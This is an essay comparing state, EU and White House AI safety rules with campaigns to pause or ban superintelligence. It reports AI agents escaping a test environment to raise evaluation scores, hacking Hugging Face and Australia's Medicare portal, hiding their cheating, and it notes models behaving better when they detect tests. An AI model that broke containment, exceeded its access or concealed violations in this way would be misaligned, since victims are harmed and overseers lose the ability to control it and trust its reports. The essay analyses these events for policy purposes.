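# Moderate AI Regulation and the Aims of Existential-Risk Advocates

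## Which proposals are being compared, and who supports them?

Moderate proposals to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) let development continue but require measures such as disclosure of safety practices, incident reports, testing or audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares laws of roughly this sort passed by California, New York and Illinois. Stricter proposals would pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence, meaning machines more capable than people. Supporters of these stricter proposals have written open letters, held protests and won some backing in Congress, but no such proposal has become American law so far.

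Many people on both sides believe that AI could kill everyone. They mostly disagree about how to prevent this, especially about whether passing the modest rules makes the drastic ones more or less likely.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so legislators often define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations.

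Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct, or that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. The idea reached a wide public in May 2023 through a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed it (Goudarzi, 2023).

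Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Legal definitions differ, and some campaigners use a stricter definition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a prohibition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

One feared route to such systems is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human direction. Part of the worry is that people may have no time to check one generation of models before it produces the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in June 2026 that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

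Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. A tester might ask the model to hack a computer or to copy itself onto another machine. Testing dangerous abilities is itself risky. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

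### From disclosure to a ban

The proposals fit roughly on one scale, ordered by how much each would constrain the building of AI. From mildest to strictest:

1. Disclosure. Developers publish a safety framework, which describes how they evaluate and address catastrophic risks, and a model card with each release, which describes the model. LawAI, a legal research institute, uses "transparency" for this pair of duties.

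2. Incident reporting. Developers tell the government when something goes badly wrong. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, reportable events include a loss of control and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explained.

3. Testing and audit. Someone other than the developer examines the models or the company's safety work. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported.

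4. Blocking power. A regulator can stop a model's release or use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

5. Speed limit. The government caps how fast AI capabilities, or the inputs to them, may grow. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, hold companies to such bounds.

6. Pause. Developers stop training more powerful models for a time. An open letter of March 2023 proposed at least six months.

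7. Ban. The law forbids superintelligence outright. Senator Bernie Sanders wants this, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, noted.

The first three steps are clearly moderate and the last two are clearly strict. Blocking power and speed limits are harder to place. Blocking power lets AI development as a whole continue, but a regulator that refused every application would impose something close to a pause. Supporters of a speed limit often call it pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level get built in a given jurisdiction. By that definition, a very slow pace differs from a pause only in degree.

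Hashim and colleagues found that all three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026 combine evaluations with a power to block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act adds a speed limit.

The scale also doesn't show whether a measure is binding or how broadly it applies. A lab can drop a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but not a compulsory audit. A ban on superintelligence lasts longer than a six-month pause, but it could leave companies free to keep improving models well short of superintelligence, whereas the 2023 pause would have stopped all training of models more powerful than the best one at the time. Someone who dislikes sweeping restrictions could reasonably prefer the ban.

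### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, brought the pause into public debate. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

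The same text contains most of the moderate agenda. The signatories wanted outside experts to audit shared safety protocols. They also wanted new regulators, oversight of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI. They evidently saw no conflict between a pause and ordinary regulation, since the pause was meant to allow time for the other measures.

The reactions showed that people "worried about AI" held many different views. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) pointed out that the heads of the largest companies selling the technology, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, were not among the signatories. Two months later Altman and Hassabis signed the sentence about extinction, but agreeing that the danger was real did not commit them to stopping.

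Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, thought the letter far too weak. He wrote in TIME magazine that "we need to shut it all down", a line Justen quotes in *A guide to the AI tribes*, and he was willing to see governments destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a shutdown.

Other critics rejected the letter's overall view of the problem. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they called the risks from "powerful digital minds" imaginary, and a distraction from exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated corporate power.

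The most informative debate on pausing AI took place later in 2023, among people who all thought AI dangerous. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity whose community has long worked on extinction risks, hosted it, and the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought* summarised it. Nobody argued for the six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter calling for it. The pause was a compromise between positions, and few people supported it for its own sake.

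The objections were practical. Labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers might make one sudden leap when it ended instead of several gradual steps. Researchers would then have less chance to find problems in simpler systems first. The companies most likely to comply were also the ones that cared most about safety.

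What participants wanted instead varied widely:

- Some favoured a pause timed for the moment just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers would have the best models to study.

- David Manheim proposed pausing until governments had set up a regulator, which would then watch new frontier models for signs of danger. This is a strict measure with a moderate one as its exit condition.

- Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. The case for one is strongest if an AI could deceive its regulators, or do catastrophic damage from inside the test itself.

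- Nora Belrose opposed any pause. In her view alignment research (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) was going fairly well, and a pause would drive development towards illegal labs and less careful countries.

Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. That seems right for this group. Belrose and Bensinger both wanted humanity to survive, but they expected different things of AI systems and of governments. People who fear AI can also disagree about policy. The blog's author put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but still thought a future without AI was the worse bet, because he thought civilisation was even more likely to collapse or badly decline within a century without it. He did allow that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot. West's guests came mostly from one intellectual community, though,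 so the debate is little guide to the views of critics such as Gebru, who did not accept the premise.

### The groups in late 2026

AI companies are the hardest to place, because their leaders' statements and their lobbying support different steps. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and a licence is a form of blocking power. After the July 2026 break-in, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. By the end of November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

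Anthropic has gone further in public. In June it proposed a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, and its chief executive has since set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in October to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Endorsing a pause that begins only when every rival agrees requires little of a company today, so a bill it lobbies for is probably the better guide to its position.

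More than 1,200 staff at these companies, including senior executives, signed a July 2026 statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask it to slow development now.

Moderate safety organisations work mainly on the first four steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project all signed a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). The signatories ask for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They take the danger seriously, describing "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity".

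Campaigners for a pause or ban include Yudkowsky, the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and KPBS (2025) reported his warning that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity. But the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of Soares's institute also signed the September letter, so at least some campaigners for strict aims will ask for moderate measures too.

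The lead lawmakers behind the three moderate state laws, in turn, do not think such laws are enough. In September 2026 they called on the frontier labs to agree on a common pace. They wrote in a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing is likely the only mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe.

Critics who think existential risk is overstated are a looser group. The best known are the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a transformative but "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. This view gives little reason to support a pause, but it is compatible with much ordinary regulation.

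Critics concerned mainly with present harms often want strict rules. For reasons unrelated to extinction, Gebru and colleagues would require companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and would hold them accountable for what their products produce.

Opponents of regulation would prefer none of these proposals. Justen, who discloses that a major funder of AI safety work also funds the journalism centre that employs him, traces this camp from online "accelerationists" to investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. They fear that governments will abuse regulatory powers, that large companies will use safety rules to shut out smaller rivals, and that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Some on the political right disagree with them. In July 2025 Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley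 joined Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing a plan to penalise states that regulate AI, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1.

### Three meanings of "in tension"

People who say that moderate measures and strict aims are "in tension" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A government could probably carry out both sets of measures, since the 2023 letter proposed a pause and audits together. But the purposes behind them may conflict. Altman wants to keep building smarter AI and Soares wants to stop, and both could support the same audit bill while hoping for opposite outcomes.

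Pursuing one aim might obstruct the other, even though the two are compatible in principle. Legislators have limited time and may consider the subject closed after passing a weak law. Hashim makes this argument against Anthropic's draft, which he thinks could forestall stronger regulation when lawmakers are unusually open to it. Conversely, a campaign for a ban could use up support that an audit bill needs. Both claims are about what legislatures will do next, so reading the bills cannot settle them.

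Finally, one aim might lose support because people associate it with the other. Gebru and colleagues liked some of the 2023 letter's recommendations, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". Opponents of regulation have an interest in encouraging that reaction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. That label is broad enough to be applied to the sponsor of a reporting rule as easily as to someone who wants every large data centre shut. Polls and voting records could show whether people do apply it that broadly and whether it changes any votes.

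## What do transparency, incident reporting and testing rules require?

Moderate AI laws mostly require a developer to write down how it handles catastrophic risk, follow what it wrote, and tell an official if something goes badly wrong. Of the three American state laws, only California's was in force in early December 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

### California's SB 53

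The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework covering how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes based on the results, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses only in-house. The law lists ten such topics and lets the company decide what to say about each. The company must then follow its framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.

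Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers need only give basics such as the release date and intended uses. "Release" means giving a third party access for more than testing or development, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report. For internal models, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a non-public summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months.

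Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four things count:

- unauthorised access to model weights, tampering with them or theft of them, if someone dies or suffers injury as a result

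- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about

- loss of control of a model, again only if it causes death or injury

- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A single incident counts as "catastrophic" if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

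If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have to report it under the first heading only if someone was hurt. The act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which also counts property damage from stolen weights.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and are capped at $1 million per violation. For any company big enough to be liable, that cap is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

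The act also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Employees without those duties have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York and Illinois

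New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same outline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. The act shares some key definitions with California's law but requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

New York's 72-hour deadline is less strict than it sounds. According to Hochul's memo on signing the first version, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. On that reading, a company could investigate for a month before making that determination and still report on time. California's 15 days start at discovery, which may come much earlier.

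Incident reports under New York's RAISE Act go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the office's costs, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Unlike California's law, RAISE has no whistleblower protections, CSIS found.

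The new office can write rules, which may be the most important difference from California. If New York's reports have too little detail to be useful, officials may be able to ask for more without waiting for a new statute.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, also closely follows the California model. Its main additions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), are stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and mandatory independent audits. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an outside party each year to audit their compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois's penalties rise from $1 million for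 a first violation to $3 million for later ones.

The Illinois bill, as legislators passed it, requires critical safety incidents to be reported to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

### The EU code and the White House Accord

CSIS concluded that the European Union's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The harms covered include disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment.

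The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, which is binding. A company can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then satisfy the Commission in another way. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. They also commit to using independent outside evaluators, except in some cases, such as when they can't find a qualified one.

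The code sets reporting deadlines by type of incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

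The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much looser. It is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Duball calls it a "self-regulatory" framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The White House added deadlines on 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

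The companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled the minimum standards. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, so this order may not be a problem. But an auditor has little leverage if the company rejects a finding, because the company picks and pays the auditor and no regulator enforces the commitments.

### What testing and audits can show

Red-teaming is a good way to prove that a model can do something dangerous, because one success is enough. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model "critical" for cyber risk, meaning that it can carry out advanced cyberattacks autonomously. The rating is useful evidence of the model's ability, but it doesn't show how often the model would attack a system without being asked.

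Failing to find a problem is weaker evidence than finding one. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. (If the rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) Ten thousand clean trials therefore rule out, at that confidence level, a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000.

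A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 might be reassuring for a chatbot, but OpenAI's review of its agents' past behaviour covered billions of runs, and at that rate a billion runs would produce 300,000 failures. A tester with ten thousand trials would have only a 1% chance of seeing a behaviour that appears once in a million runs, yet that behaviour would occur about a thousand times in a billion runs.

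Even this arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use. They often don't, and running more trials of the same kind doesn't fix that. An agent with internet access and a week to work is in a very different situation from one answering a set of test questions. Many copies working together may do things that a single copy never does. A model might also behave better when it can detect a test.

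California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them while training and experimenting (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026). If so, outsiders who test the public version and find no problems still learn little about the version running inside the lab. Testers can reduce this problem by also examining the model without safeguards, in conditions similar to those in which staff use it, but they need the company's permission or a law that gives them access.

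An auditor reads records, interviews staff and checks whether the company did what it promised. This can catch a skipped test or a misleading public statement, which red-teaming would miss. But under the state laws the company largely writes its own promises, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass its audit easily. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan and Forlini about SB 53.

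Between June and September 2026, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a yearly audit would examine most models only after people had started using them.

I expect audits to make companies more careful, since their staff know that someone will check, and that is a reason to require them. But this added care does not make a passed audit good evidence that a model will behave safely in a situation nobody tested.

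### The Medicare breach as a test case

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

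- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally, after a retrospective review.

- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It said it had found no evidence that the model had reached patient records or personal information.

- On 11 September, about 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it.

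- The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told the public about the incident and said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

The email came 83 days after the breach. The table applies each rule to the case, including rules not yet in force. It assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest date that fits the documents, and recognised at once what kind of incident it was.

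| Rule | In force on 12 August? | Who would receive the report | Last day to report | Would the breach count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Yes | California Office of Emergency Services | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| RAISE Act | No | New York Department of Financial Services | 15 August | Probably not |
| SB 315 | No | Illinois emergency agency and attorney general | 15 August | Probably not |
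| EU code | Yes | EU AI Office | 17 August | Doubtful |
| White House Accord | No | No reporting deadline announced | None | Not applicable |

The incident falls outside SB 53's definition. Nobody was killed or injured, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The clause on deception covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas this agent got past someone else's security. New York's and Illinois's laws borrow heavily from California's definitions, so their shorter deadlines would probably not have mattered.

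The EU code comes closest to requiring a report, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt. But OpenAI could have argued that the duty didn't apply because the victim was outside the EU and the agent was internal, or that access to a statistics portal wasn't serious enough.

Even if all of these rules had applied, none would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. SB 53 lets California officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list foreign governments. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Only the 24-hour rule might have led to a warning to the Australian government, because it requires notice to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident. That rule applies only when lives are in imminent danger.

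Slow reporting also accounts for less of the delay than the headlines suggest. Up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have cut most of the remaining 29 days but none of the 54. Shortening that earlier period would take a rule that makes companies monitor their agents while they run.

On 21 August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The Medicare breach seems to fit that description. By 21 August, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for at least nine days, and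 the company did not email Services Australia for another twenty days.

### SB 53's first year

Most of what the public knows about SB 53's performance comes from the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's escaped agents. One victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. That attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to California's complaint. Yet the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later, and those did not trigger the law either.

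The expert group convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom had warned about this kind of difficulty. It said in June 2025 that "adverse events" would be hard to define clearly for a reporting system, and that governments might lack the staff to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The legislators chose a definition that spares companies from reporting trivial faults, but it also excluded the most alarming AI incident of the law's first year.

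Even a wider definition would not have produced a quick report, because the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers the incident. According to the complaint, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and, by its own account, learned of the attack days later from the victim, Hugging Face.

State officials used other legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena for more details about the security of OpenAI's models, Duball reported. The November lawsuit's caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. Opponents of AI-specific rules could reasonably cite the suit as evidence that older laws already cover dangerous conduct, though a lawsuit comes after the damage. This one followed an attack that the victim had detected and the company had admitted, and Bonta would have had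 nothing to investigate if the attack had stayed secret.

The main evidence on compliance is an allegation by the Midas Project, which in September accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to meet the law, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini found no such tiers in the documents for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the last two under an older internal policy, which according to the Midas Project doesn't include loss of control.

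OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and described the older policy as the foundation of its approach. It said its newer framework explains how those practices align with legal requirements. The strength of that defence depends on how a court would read the framework's wording, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The underlying complaint still looks strong to me, because a company that says it will assign tiers and then releases models without them has not done what it promised.

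The episode also shows SB 53 being useful, because outsiders could check OpenAI's conduct against a specific promise that the law had required it to publish and keep. But a company that promises less has less to breach, so strict enforcement could lead developers to write vaguer frameworks unless the state also requires detail.

Incident reporting is harder to judge because there is not yet an official public account of how many reports the state has received or what it did with them. The Office of Emergency Services will start producing annual summaries, with names removed, in January 2027. By then, the Department of Technology must also give the legislature its first advice on whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers.

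The fullest study so far, *Trust but Verify*, is a guide to carrying out SB 53 and does not audit how companies have behaved. In this November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind the law and work through the choices officials face in applying each part, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to demand in frameworks, and how to sort incident reports. They argue that lawmakers face a dilemma because acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy.

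The report calls the law "a critical first step" and identifies three gaps. It says California needs stronger capacity to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, a way to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement.

The report's contributors work close to the subject, which helps their expertise more than their independence. One member of the writing group now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Still, the first two gaps they identified match what happened in 2026, and the Medicare and Hugging Face cases support the second especially well.

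The first gap may be the hardest to close under the present law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a system in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify the results. But SB 53 gives no official the right to test a model or inspect a lab. The state can read what a developer sends, sue over breaches it finds, and offer whistleblowers some protection. It still depends on the company for most information about what happens inside.

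## What do advocates of a pause or a ban want?

A state that depends on AI companies for information could send inspectors to their labs. Many advocates of a pause or a ban would support this but don't think it would be enough. Full access to a lab might show an inspector more of what the company is doing without stopping it from building something that nobody can control.

### The case for stopping

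Advocates of a pause or a ban argue that superintelligence may come soon, that nobody knows how to control it, that tests on weaker systems may not show how it would behave, and that nobody could undo a failure. Most critics accept some of these claims and reject others.

The claim about timing starts from the companies' goals. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told an interviewer at the Carnegie Endowment that the companies are explicitly racing to build AI that exceeds people in all mental tasks. He believes them, although many people dismiss such talk as a story for investors.

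Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, points to how badly experts have predicted AI progress. In late 2025 he debated a ban with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, on a podcast transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark recalled that six years earlier, most professors he knew had thought AI was decades away from mastering language at a human level. He also cited a measure of general ability he had helped design, on which GPT-4 was 27% of the way to human-level general AI and GPT-5 was 57%.

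AI has since begun to speed up its own development. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

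The argument doesn't depend on a particular date, though. Tegmark said he would worry about superintelligence whether it was three years away or ten, because he thinks people are closer to building it than to controlling it.

Ball also expects fast progress but doubts that it will be so dangerous. He guessed that by roughly 2030 a system would have largely solved mathematics, be accelerating AI research, and be better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without posing the risks that Tegmark fears. Other critics, including Gebru, Narayanan and Kapoor, reject the premise that progress will be so fast.

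The best public evidence on control comes from systems well short of superintelligence. When Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Those agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). So current methods don't reliably make agents obey. Better methods might still arrive in time, as Nora Belrose and other optimists about alignment research expect.

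Ball also answered that no leading lab would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the US government. He may be right about releases, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got out during a test. MIRI also worries about this stage, and argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that superintelligence would threaten everyone even before a company deployed it internally.

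Tests on weaker systems can't show whether a system able to escape would do so. A model that can't break out of its test environment will stay inside whether or not it would leave if it could. Its successor may be the first that can break out, and may also be better at recognising a test. Only an experiment on the dangerous system itself would then be fully informative.

Ball accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating, so they have to build at least big parts of it in a constrained setting. A ban would leave that work to one officially approved group, and he thinks such a monopoly could itself be dangerous. Supporters of a total stop, such as Rob Bensinger, see the experiment as the hazard, and the two sides disagree about whether the constraints would hold.

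The last step of the argument is that some technologies are too dangerous to manage by trial and error. After accidents with fire and cars, societies wrote fire codes and required seat belts. Tegmark thinks this approach works well for most technology, including most AI, but not for hydrogen bombs, where even one mistake is too many. He thinks it suits superintelligence even less. In the worst-case estimate he cited, a nuclear war with Russia would kill 99% of Americans but leave about 3 million alive, whereas people who lost control to superintelligence might never regain it.

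Ball conceded that the risk of extinction or a pandemic can justify policies that go beyond liability, because lawsuits can't compensate anyone for extinction and even a pandemic could cost far more than any company could pay. But he hasn't seen a persuasive account of how, mechanically, AI would cause extinction. When the debate's host asked for his probability of doom, he said 0.01%. According to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that rebroadcast the debate, he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. The podcast's host, who supports a ban, couldn't get his own estimate below 1%.

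Taken literally, a 0.01% risk of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of regulation. So a low estimate of the risk doesn't fully explain Ball's opposition. He also doubts governments could run a ban well, and he expects it to cost a lot.

### Campaigners' proposals

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a single demand: a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. According to The Cognitive Revolution, signatories include Turing Award winners who pioneered deep learning and the chief executive of the Chinese lab Zhipu AI.

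The Statement is conditional but, unlike the 2023 letter with its six months, has no time limit. It doesn't specify who would enforce it or who would decide when the scientists agree. A petition can leave those questions open, but a law would have to settle them, and the choice of who judges scientific agreement could be very contentious. If 80% of alignment researchers declared a method safe and the rest expected it to kill everyone, both sides could claim that the wording supported them.

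PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful general AI systems. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would enforce it. Training could resume once developers knew how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. Some of its advocates describe the goal as stopping at the current level of capability, which is easier to write into law than "superintelligence". But that level keeps rising, so the same demand would achieve less with each year that passes without a treaty.

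In its 2024 plan, the campaign group ControlAI aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years by prohibiting it and some of the steps towards it, such as AIs that improve other AIs or can break out of their environment. National regulators would license other powerful models, and international institutions would follow. Connor Leahy, who founded the AI safety company Conjecture, said on the Modern CTO Podcast that an outright ban might be the safest path, since the alternative is to pretend that people already understand superintelligence.

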